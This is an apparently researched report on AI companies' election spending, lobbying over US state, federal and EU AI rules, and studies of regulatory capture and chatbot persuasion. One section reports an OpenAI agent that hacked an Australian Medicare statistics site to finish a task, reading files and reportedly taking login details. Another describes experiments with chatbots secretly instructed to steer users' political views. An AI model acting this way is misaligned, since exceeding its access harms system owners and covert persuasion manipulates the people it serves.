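Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by tech workers, wants stronger rules. The side that favours regulation succeeded in Colorado and in North Carolina, where Buckhout lost. But Public First also lost in Alabama, and AI groups on both sides mostly backed Republicans in these races.

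### What the results can and cannot show

A super PAC can build a high win rate by supporting candidates who are already likely to win. If it supports 45 candidates who each have a 98 per cent chance and five in toss-up races, and loses all five toss-ups, it will still win about 44 of 50 races, or 88 per cent. White calls this the "back the winners" strategy. In 2024, 32 of the 39 candidates whom the crypto group Stand With Crypto endorsed had at least a 75 per cent chance of winning before the election.

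White found in *Election results* that crypto and AI spenders got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats in the 2026 primaries. But only 72 per cent of the dollars were on the winning side, because some of the most expensive efforts failed. In the general election, the sides that crypto and AI super PACs supported lost nine of the first 12 competitive races to be decided. Most of the money in those races came from crypto.

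The defeats are weak evidence that the money had no effect. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, and the AI groups had mostly supported Republicans in close races, so they would have lost many of those races however well their adverts worked. The advertising study by Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw put the price of a vote in a Senate race at about $200. At that price, $4.8 million would bring Graham roughly 24,000 votes, a little over 1 per cent of the votes in a typical South Carolina midterm. That effect is too small to see in a list of winners and losers, and the real one is probably smaller, because super PACs pay more for airtime than candidates do.

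Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems, also became an election issue. Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. People who disliked a data centre near their home may have voted against Graham whether or not they knew who was paying for her adverts. The AI money may also have hurt her by helping Andrews tie her to the industry.

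A poll gives some support to that idea. About three quarters of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had help from an AI super PAC. But Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against the industry's spending, commissioned the poll. Few voters would know about such help, because the adverts come from groups with names like Think Big and are about Trump.

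### How the spenders judge it

In an interview in early October, before the election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) treated this as an admission of failure. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, he meant that political spending would not make the public feel better about AI, and that many people in the industry were not listening to the public's concerns. He also said that he had stopped giving to candidates. Because his remark was about public opinion, it is weak evidence of whether the money won any seats. OpenAI also had its own reasons by then to keep its distance from Leading the Future.

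Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although its own side had lost races too. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, had described his group's aim differently in the summer, telling Axios that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions".

If that is the aim, spending on safe seats makes more sense. A candidate who is certain to win doesn't need $500,000 in adverts, but will probably remember who paid for them when an AI bill comes to committee. Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that officials give donors better access, and a super PAC spends far more than the donors in that study gave. The benefit would come after the election, so election results are a poor measure of it.

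### Did the money frighten legislators?

White told NPR that the super PACs were mainly trying to send a message to other candidates who might support stricter rules, since one new member of Congress would have little effect on AI law. After his defeat, Bores likewise said that his opponents had "set out to make people afraid to stand up to them".

The network's spending fits that account. By the tracker's count, Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing candidates during the cycle, all of it against Bores. It ignored Lasher, who had supported the same law but was less identified with it. A group that only wanted fewer votes for regulation would have had reason to oppose both. Making an example of Bores would be a cheaper way to influence other politicians, as in Chamon and Kaplan's model, where a threat can work without much spending.

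Legislators' actions fit it less well. Lasher kept campaigning on AI safety while the adverts against Bores ran. In Utah, the White House pressed the Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia made the AI industry's election money a campaign issue, won his race for the state Senate and said he would keep working on AI policy, according to Axios. Illinois legislators passed SB 315, an AI bill stronger than the one OpenAI had first supported, and Build American AI endorsed it afterwards. In New York and Illinois, then, the industry's groups became more accepting of the law, and legislators' support for it did not obviously weaken.

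These cases are a biased sample because open defiance gets reported, while a legislator who quietly shelved a bill after watching the Bores race would not announce it. Congress passed no major AI law in this period, but it passed little else either, so its inaction is not clear evidence that members were afraid. It had also twice rejected attempts to limit state AI laws in 2025, before most of the money arrived, so members were not simply doing what the industry wanted. So far there is some evidence that the threat failed with particular people, but very little about its effect on everyone else.

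Fairshake's record also changed in 2026, when Sherrod Brown ran for the Senate again and won, although crypto groups spent more than $64 million to defeat him and elect his opponent. White thinks members of Congress now have much less reason to fear such spending. That is probably true in general elections, but Brown, a Democrat, won Ohio in a very good year for his party, which is little reassurance to a member who faces a primary in a quiet year.

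The new Congress will allow a better test of whether the spending deters members from sponsoring AI bills, because researchers can compare members who expect a primary in 2028 with those who are retiring. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left to threaten the first group. If both groups sponsor AI bills about as often as they did before the Bores race, the $8.2 million did very little to deter them.

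## What have AI developers lobbied for, and what did they get?

AI developers have also lobbied the officials who write the rules, with mixed results. Governors vetoed or softened some state bills that the companies disliked, and European regulators proposed delaying parts of their own laws. But Congress has twice refused to stop American states from regulating AI.

### How much they spend

Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. OpenAI and Anthropic started lobbying much later. Anthropic spent $210,000 on lobbyists in 2023, its first year of lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. By 2026 it was spending more in six months than it had in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying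 spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

| Federal lobbying, $ million | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 13.1 | 5.9 | 19.0 |
| Google | 6.5 | about 3.3 | about 9.8 |
| Anthropic | 3.5 | about 2.4 | about 6.0 |
| OpenAI | 2.2 | about 1.5 | about 3.7 |
| All US utilities, at their 2025 pace | 75 | 38 | 113 |

Meta's first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), its second-quarter figures from Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), and its third-quarter figures from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The half-year figures for the other companies come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article.

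The numbers marked "about" are estimates. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an October 2026 review by the news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 23 per cent more than in the second. The estimates are based on the assumption that OpenAI and Anthropic each increased their spending at that rate, and that Google kept to its earlier pace.

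POGO's growth rate implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Stan's figures for them add up to $4.4 million. The difference may come from double counting, because a company's own report normally includes what it paid outside lobbying firms, and adding those firms' reports counts that money twice. The growth rate could still be roughly right.

OpenAI and Anthropic spend far less on lobbying than American utilities, which spent $132 million in 2024 and were on track for $150 million in 2025, according to an OpenSecrets newsletter. The two AI companies together spent less than a tenth as much over nine months, though this compares two companies with a whole industry. But their spending is growing much faster. POGO calculates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

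### What the filings show and hide

In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told Congress that they had lobbied on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement. Axios reports that Anthropic's lobbyists also worked on export controls and AI safety standards, and met members of both houses of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department.

Lobbying filings don't show what a company wanted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly argued for tight limits on selling advanced chips to China, while Nvidia wants to sell them. If both companies lobbied on "export controls", their reports would look alike. Nvidia's lobbying budget grew sevenfold in 2025, to $4.9 million, and the White House reversed its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia got what it wanted, but the lobbying may not have been decisive. President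 Trump liked the idea of the government taking a share of the revenue from the sales, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made his case to Trump in person, which the filings would not record.

Lobbying spending can also rise for reasons that have little to do with regulation. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the armed forces could use its models, and some of its lobbyists' work presumably concerned that dispute.

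Totals for "AI lobbying" are even less exact, because they include companies that have no interest in AI regulation. Moore's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports Public Citizen's finding that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, overwhelmingly for corporate interests. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts Washington lobbyists' income from AI-related work that year at almost $130 million. Truthout describes defence contractors such as the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls, whose lobbying reports mention AI because it is part of an unmanned vessel the company already sells to the Navy.

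Federal reports also leave out state and local lobbying, as Fortune (2026) points out. That is a large gap, because states have passed most of the American laws that regulate AI developers.

### The attempt to bar state AI laws

The AI industry's main request in Washington has been preemption, meaning federal law or action that overrides state laws. OpenAI publicly asked for it in March 2025, when the White House invited ideas for its AI policy, suggesting that companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government should get relief from state rules. Google also asked for federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models.

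In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep the ban. The industry argued that 50 sets of rules would be expensive to follow. According to S&P Global (2025), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that a ten-year ban would save the federal government $600 billion. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposed the ban in a newspaper article, calling it too blunt when Congress had no national standard to replace the state laws.

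On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin overstates the opposition, because some senators who supported the ban also voted to remove it. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn had been negotiating a shorter ban, and when Blackburn withdrew her support, the remaining backers, including Cruz, voted for removal rather than be recorded on the losing side. Still, Republicans controlled Congress and could not pass what the companies had asked for.

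Republican leaders tried again in November, when they considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*), but they gave up within weeks. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reports that the idea divided Republicans, and that state lawmakers, attorneys general and prominent figures in Trump's movement opposed it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argues that both attempts failed because they offered no meaningful federal standard in exchange.

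Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Companies had wanted something like this, but Trump's own views could explain the order. StateScoop quotes a post in which he wrote that AI would be "DESTROYED IN ITS INFANCY" if companies needed 50 approvals. The industry makes the same argument, and Trump may have picked it up from the executives and investors around him, so it is hard to say whose idea the order was.

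An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what followed. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, invited comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state laws.

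Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in decisions such as hiring. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to notify people. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure, but Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the legislature had already delayed it once.

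The debate in Congress moved towards combining preemption with real federal rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced models but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

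Their revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower and would bar new state requirements on AI developers only in the areas of risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set conditions on what they buy. The bill would also let the federal government restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters credited researchers and civil society groups with improving the draft.

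Washington became more open to rules partly for reasons other than lobbying. Bullock dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Until then, Trump administration officials had mostly dismissed concerns about national security risks from AI.

No preemption law has passed. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. In November Trahan proposed turning the FRONTIER Act's preemption into a "floor", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, so her version has a better chance than the industry's. A floor would not give companies one set of rules for the whole country, because California could still demand more.

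The companies were at the usual disadvantage of anyone trying to change the law, and they disagreed among themselves. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the large technology companies, lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies pushing for blanket preemption, while Anthropic opposed the 2025 ban. Most of the lobbying money came from companies that wanted state rules overridden. The head of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action exaggerates, however, in telling POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

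### California's two bills

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first major American bill on the risks of the most advanced AI models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and aimed to prevent disasters such as an AI-assisted biological attack.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Musk supported it. OpenAI wrote publicly that Congress should handle the risks it addressed, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Like Amazon's warning to Seattle, this warned legislators of a harm that the industry itself could cause. Meta objected that the bill would make it risky to release models that anyone can download and modify.

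Anthropic took a middle position. In July it asked for changes, including removing a proposed new regulator and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Legislators made several of these changes. In August Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. It therefore weakened the bill but also helped it politically. Supporters could reasonably think the changes were worth making to gain an ally in the industry, or that they gained little by making them, since Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway.

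Opponents of SB 1047 got the veto they wanted, but Newsom had other reasons for it. Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress had urged him to veto the bill. He said that it regulated models based only on their size and cost, so it would miss smaller models used in dangerous ways, and he signed several narrower AI laws in the same month. Nobody can show that he would have signed the bill if the companies had not opposed it. But he also wanted to keep AI companies in the state, which gave them influence even without lobbying.

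Newsom then asked a group of academics to recommend something better. Their report emphasised transparency, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI had asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European standards as enough, but later called the law a "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (quoted in Matsui 2025, a letter from the California congresswoman Doris Matsui). The companies got a much milder law than SB 1047, but it was also the kind that the governor's advisers had recommended.

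### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on it. Industry groups asked her to veto it. She signed it in December, about a week after Trump's executive order, on the condition that legislators amend it to look more like California's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as agreed |
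|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of disaster | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million | $10 million, $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations |

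The most important change was the removal of the ban on releasing dangerous models, which would have let the state go to court over a release. Without the ban, a developer can comply by describing its safeguards truthfully, even if they are poor. The fines also fell by 90%, but this mattered less, because a company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing could have afforded even a $30 million fine.

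The industry failed to get the bill vetoed but gained most of what a weaker bill could offer. Hochul presented the law as a common standard with California. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, also favoured similar rules across states. He told Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025) that a patchwork would not be a great outcome in the long run, and that state lawmakers had already worked to make their bills similar. A wish for uniformity might explain why New York matched California, but it doesn't explain why New York adopted California's weaker standard, because California could have moved towards New York's. Hochul kept the 72-hour deadline that the bill's supporters wanted and added an office to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result while continuing to ask for a federal law.

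### The European Union

Lobbying over the European Union's AI Act provides the best evidence of a gap between AI developers' public and private positions. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, toured the world calling for AI regulation. That June, Time magazine published documents it had obtained from the European Commission under freedom of information rules. They showed that in 2022 OpenAI had argued to officials that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as "high risk", the category with the strictest duties. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 was not itself high-risk but could have high-risk uses.

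The two positions were not strictly contradictory, since a company can favour regulation and still object to a particular rule. But OpenAI raised its objection with officials, and the public heard only its general support. The final Act kept general-purpose models out of the high-risk category and gave them separate, lighter duties, with extra ones for the most powerful models. OpenAI therefore got part of what it wanted, although it is unclear how much its paper mattered, because many companies and some governments said the same.

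Some of those governments were protecting their own companies. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for such models with codes of conduct, which would have helped France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, advocated for Mistral. The binding rules survived, with exemptions for some openly released models. France's wish for a national AI champion would be enough to explain its position, but the former minister probably made it easier for Mistral to be heard.

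The Act left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, academics and campaigners. Birhane, Angius and colleagues argue in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that the code became weaker with each draft until protections for human rights were optional. Companies influenced the text, but the drafters also had to produce something that developers would sign voluntarily. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the final version of July 2025. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went beyond the Act.

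In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk rules, which cover uses such as hiring and credit decisions, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest for most systems. Large European and American companies had asked for a pause, and Birhane and colleagues accuse the Commission of uncritically accepting the industry's call to simplify the Act. But the bodies writing the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were running late, European leaders were worried about slow growth, and the Trump administration was attacking EU technology laws. The companies' request probably helped, but the Commission might well have proposed some delay without it. The rules for general-purpose models, which concern AI developers most, had already taken effect on time in August 2025.

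### How companies influence AI policy

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied how AI companies reach policymakers. In January and February 2024, they conducted 17 interviews with people who had seen this happen, including congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and campaign groups. The study concerns regulatory capture, which they define as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, influence that improves a law or fails to change it is not capture.

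| Channel | Interviews that raised it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Meetings, dinners and other direct contact with policymakers |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing research through funding and access to computing |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts, or publishing only flattering ones |
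| Status | 7 | Benefiting from politicians' respect for technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing what journalists report |

Agenda-setting includes the claim that regulation would make America lose an "arms race" with China. It also includes voluntary safety policies, which can become the starting point for laws. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish the kind of safety plan that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already written. One interviewee said that large companies may support such rules because the rules impose the companies' existing practices on their competitors.

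Most interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak AI rules or none at all. Only three interviews raised the use of AI policy to affect competition, although people often suspect that AI developers support regulation to shut out smaller rivals. One expert thought that this argument made no sense when training a model could cost a billion dollars. The state laws support that expert's view, because SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

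This early work was done before any American state had passed a law on advanced AI models. The sample was small and included nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer also showed people a list of channels before asking which mattered, which may have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding from their results that it had. The counts reflect what worried experts in early 2024 and do not measure how much each channel changed the law.

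Donations and gifts have clearly grown as a channel of influence since then. Experts identified them as currently important in only four interviews, though another expert expected them to become so. Two years later, the industry was funding some of the most expensive primary campaigns in the country.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies influence regulators in another way, by overwhelming them with technical information. The study collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests for views on AI and counted the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Trade associations cited more government and legal sources than individual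 companies did, which may mean that companies leave the formal arguments to them.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little sign of capture. That seems right, but companies that can get a meeting have less need to persuade in writing. They also sort comments by the type of organisation that sent them, so they count a comment from a charity or university that takes a company's money as independent. The earlier research on corporate grants to nonprofits suggests this could hide some of the companies' influence. The study does not trace whether the comments changed any rule.

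Birhane and colleagues listed 27 ways in which capture can happen and found 249 examples in 100 news articles. The most common categories were influence over public debate, and breaking or stretching laws on subjects such as privacy and copyright. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape and harms the national interest. These findings agree with the interviews about the importance of agenda-setting, but news articles were always likely to emphasize it, because executives make such arguments in public and hold most of their meetings in private. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs.

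They use "capture" more broadly than Wei and colleagues, who apply it only when the resulting policy is bad for the public. By that definition, the veto of SB 1047 was capture only if the companies caused it and the bill would have done more good than harm. The people who fought over the bill still disagree about both.

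## Does AI companies' political activity raise problems that other industries' does not?

Campaign Legal Center describes AI companies as following the oil and drug industries, which have spent heavily on elections and lobbying for decades. AI may still need separate treatment because its developers differ from most companies in what they know, what their product can do and how far the effects of bad rules could spread. Some of these differences are less new than they look.

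### Private knowledge

Companies usually know more about their products than the officials who regulate them. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in 2023 that Exxon's scientists forecast global warming accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly questioned climate science. AI developers have a similar advantage because they train and test each model before anyone outside can use it.

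In June 2026 OpenAI was running an internal agent, a model that can take actions on the internet, without the safeguards of its public products. Its task was to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, 2026). When the agent couldn't find the figure, it broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It ran commands on the server without a password, read internal files and left a file of its own. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that the breach had affected any individual (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, transcript, 2026).

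Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of what followed from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for security tips from the public | 83 |
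| 11 September | Government staff notice the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI didn't know about the breach for most of the summer either. It found the evidence while checking old training runs, after its agents had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July. A law requiring companies to report incidents would have made no difference in those weeks unless it also required companies to look for them.

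OpenAI took about another month to tell the government. Albanese called both the delay and the use of a public mailbox unacceptable, though his own officials took more than a week to tell his office. The email may also have been wrong on an important point. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but Stanciuc, writing after OpenAI's public apology, reports that the agent stole login details.

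The delay matters for lobbying because Congress was considering rules for AI developers that summer, and OpenAI had lobbyists in Washington. For about a month, the company knew about an incident directly relevant to those rules and legislators did not. Nobody has shown that OpenAI delayed disclosure to influence the debate, and its staff were reviewing billions of runs. But a company that learns of such an incident before legislators do can influence the debate by choosing when to disclose it.

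Drug companies also learn about side effects before anyone else. By law, they must give their trial results to a regulator before they can sell a drug, and report serious unexpected reactions within 15 days once it is on sale. American AI laws are weaker. California's SB 53 mostly covers incidents that injure people or raise the risk of a catastrophe, so it probably would not have covered a break-in at a statistics website. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not have covered the break-in at all.

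Companies in many industries have long known things about their products that the public did not, but this problem is harder to correct in AI than in most industries. In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill linked smoking to lung cancer by interviewing hospital patients, without needing anything from the tobacco companies. Outside researchers cannot study an AI model without its developer's help if the model exists only on the developer's computers.

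In this case, disclosure led to political action. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying the company had been constructive and open since the breach became public. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, but Sam Altman did not (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). The government still decided to require companies to report AI breaches (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026). It also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

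### Harm to people without a vote

Australians had no say in the American rules that governed OpenAI's training, and US law bars foreign nationals from giving money to American candidates or super PACs. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, so if an AI risk fell evenly on everyone, about 96 per cent of the people exposed would have no vote in the country that regulates most of the leading developers.

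The same is true of oil. Carbon dioxide from American cars warms Bangladesh, and it will affect people not yet born. The American mortgage market helped cause the 2008 financial crisis, which put people out of work in countries with no influence over the market's rules. AI is unusual only if its harms could be much larger or harder to undo.

Even if every American had equal influence over Congress, Australians would still have none, so corporate lobbying is not what deprives people abroad of a voice. But lobbying does affect them indirectly. American voters face many of the same risks, so the rules they would choose for their own safety would partly protect people abroad, and a company that gets those rules weakened also weakens that protection. American voters might also accept risks to foreigners, however, in return for jobs and tax revenue at home.

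Irreversible harm is a stronger reason for treating AI differently. Campaign Legal Center notes that some insiders see a real possibility that AI will destroy humankind. Pluralists defend lobbying partly because losers can organise and win later, as students eventually did when Congress ended federal guarantees for banks' student loans. That defence fails if the losers may not get another chance. Smaller mistakes can be permanent too, because a company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot take back the copies.

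The weight this concern deserves depends on how likely such a disaster is, and experts disagree widely about that. The evidence on climate change is much firmer. Delaying AI can also do permanent harm, for example to patients who die before it helps to find a treatment. Still, a legislature can repeal an overly strict rule after five years, while some effects of an overly lax one could be permanent. Lobbying against safety rules is therefore more worrying when the worst outcome is a catastrophe than when it is an expensive mistake.

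### Rules written early

Early rules can last much longer than legislators intend. In 1957 Congress limited nuclear companies' liability for accidents through the Price-Anderson Act, a ten-year measure to help a young industry get insurance. Congress has renewed it ever since, most recently in 2024, and it now runs until the end of 2065. A 1996 law that shields websites from liability for most of what their users post still governs social media companies that did not exist when Congress wrote it.

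If rules last, the companies that shape them early get more for their money. Suppose a rule would save an AI developer $100 million a year, and lobbying raises its chance of passing by one percentage point. The lobbying is worth $3 million if the rule lasts three years and up to $30 million if it lasts 30. Over that time the company may also grow richer and better able to defend the rule. Campaign Legal Center reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already worth close to $1 trillion each.

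So far, though, AI rules have not lasted long. Colorado replaced its AI law before it took full effect, and the first Obernolte–Trahan draft would have overridden state laws for only three years. But companies that influence rules early do not always lose their advantage when the rules change quickly. If a law covers only the kinds of model that existed when legislators wrote it, and lobbying then blocks any update, newer models may go unregulated while the law remains in force.

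AI companies have a chance to shape the first rules for their industry, as railways, broadcasters and crypto companies did. This timing is a good reason to pay attention to AI lobbying now, but it does not set the industry apart.

### A product that can persuade

Unlike petrol or cigarettes, chatbots can argue with the people who buy them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how persuasive they are. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models that had been told to win them over to a particular position. The conversations covered 707 political issues. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the average persuasive conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side. Conversations with two of the models were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than 200-word messages that the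 same models wrote. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

How developers trained and instructed a model affected its persuasiveness more than its size did. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

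The more persuasive models were often less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people who initially disagreed by 26.5 points, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. A model that persuasive and inaccurate would strengthen Bennett's case for limits.

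These abilities are not confined to the big developers. Hackenburg and colleagues paired a small, freely available model with software that chose the most persuasive of 12 possible replies, and this made the model about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. An oil company could therefore build a persuasive chatbot too, but it lacks a large number of people who already bring it their questions.

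Newer experiments confirm that chatbots can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than skilled people in written conversation. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) randomly assigned people to chatbots from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that argued about immigration or the minimum wage. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tended to be the most persuasive.

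But in all these studies the researchers arranged the conversation, whereas a developer that wanted to influence its users secretly would have to wait for them to raise the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this kind of influence by building their own chatbot service and recruiting registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

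| | Eight weeks of secret steering | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| Typical number of words about basic income in a conversation that raised it | 54 | 212 |
| Rise in users' sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

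Secret steering did little to change users' minds about basic income, partly because the subject seldom came up. Four in ten users in the steered group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. Users whose earlier conversations had offered more openings heard more arguments but changed their minds no more than the rest. People in the steered group were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it, so a real company would lose customers.

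The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. If that effect faded as much in a month as effects did in the British experiments, about 0.14 would remain, still four times the effect of secret steering. The steering was also restrained, and a company could train a model specifically to persuade. But the researchers paid people to use the service and chose a policy on which few Americans have firm views, so the same method would probably have less effect in a presidential election.

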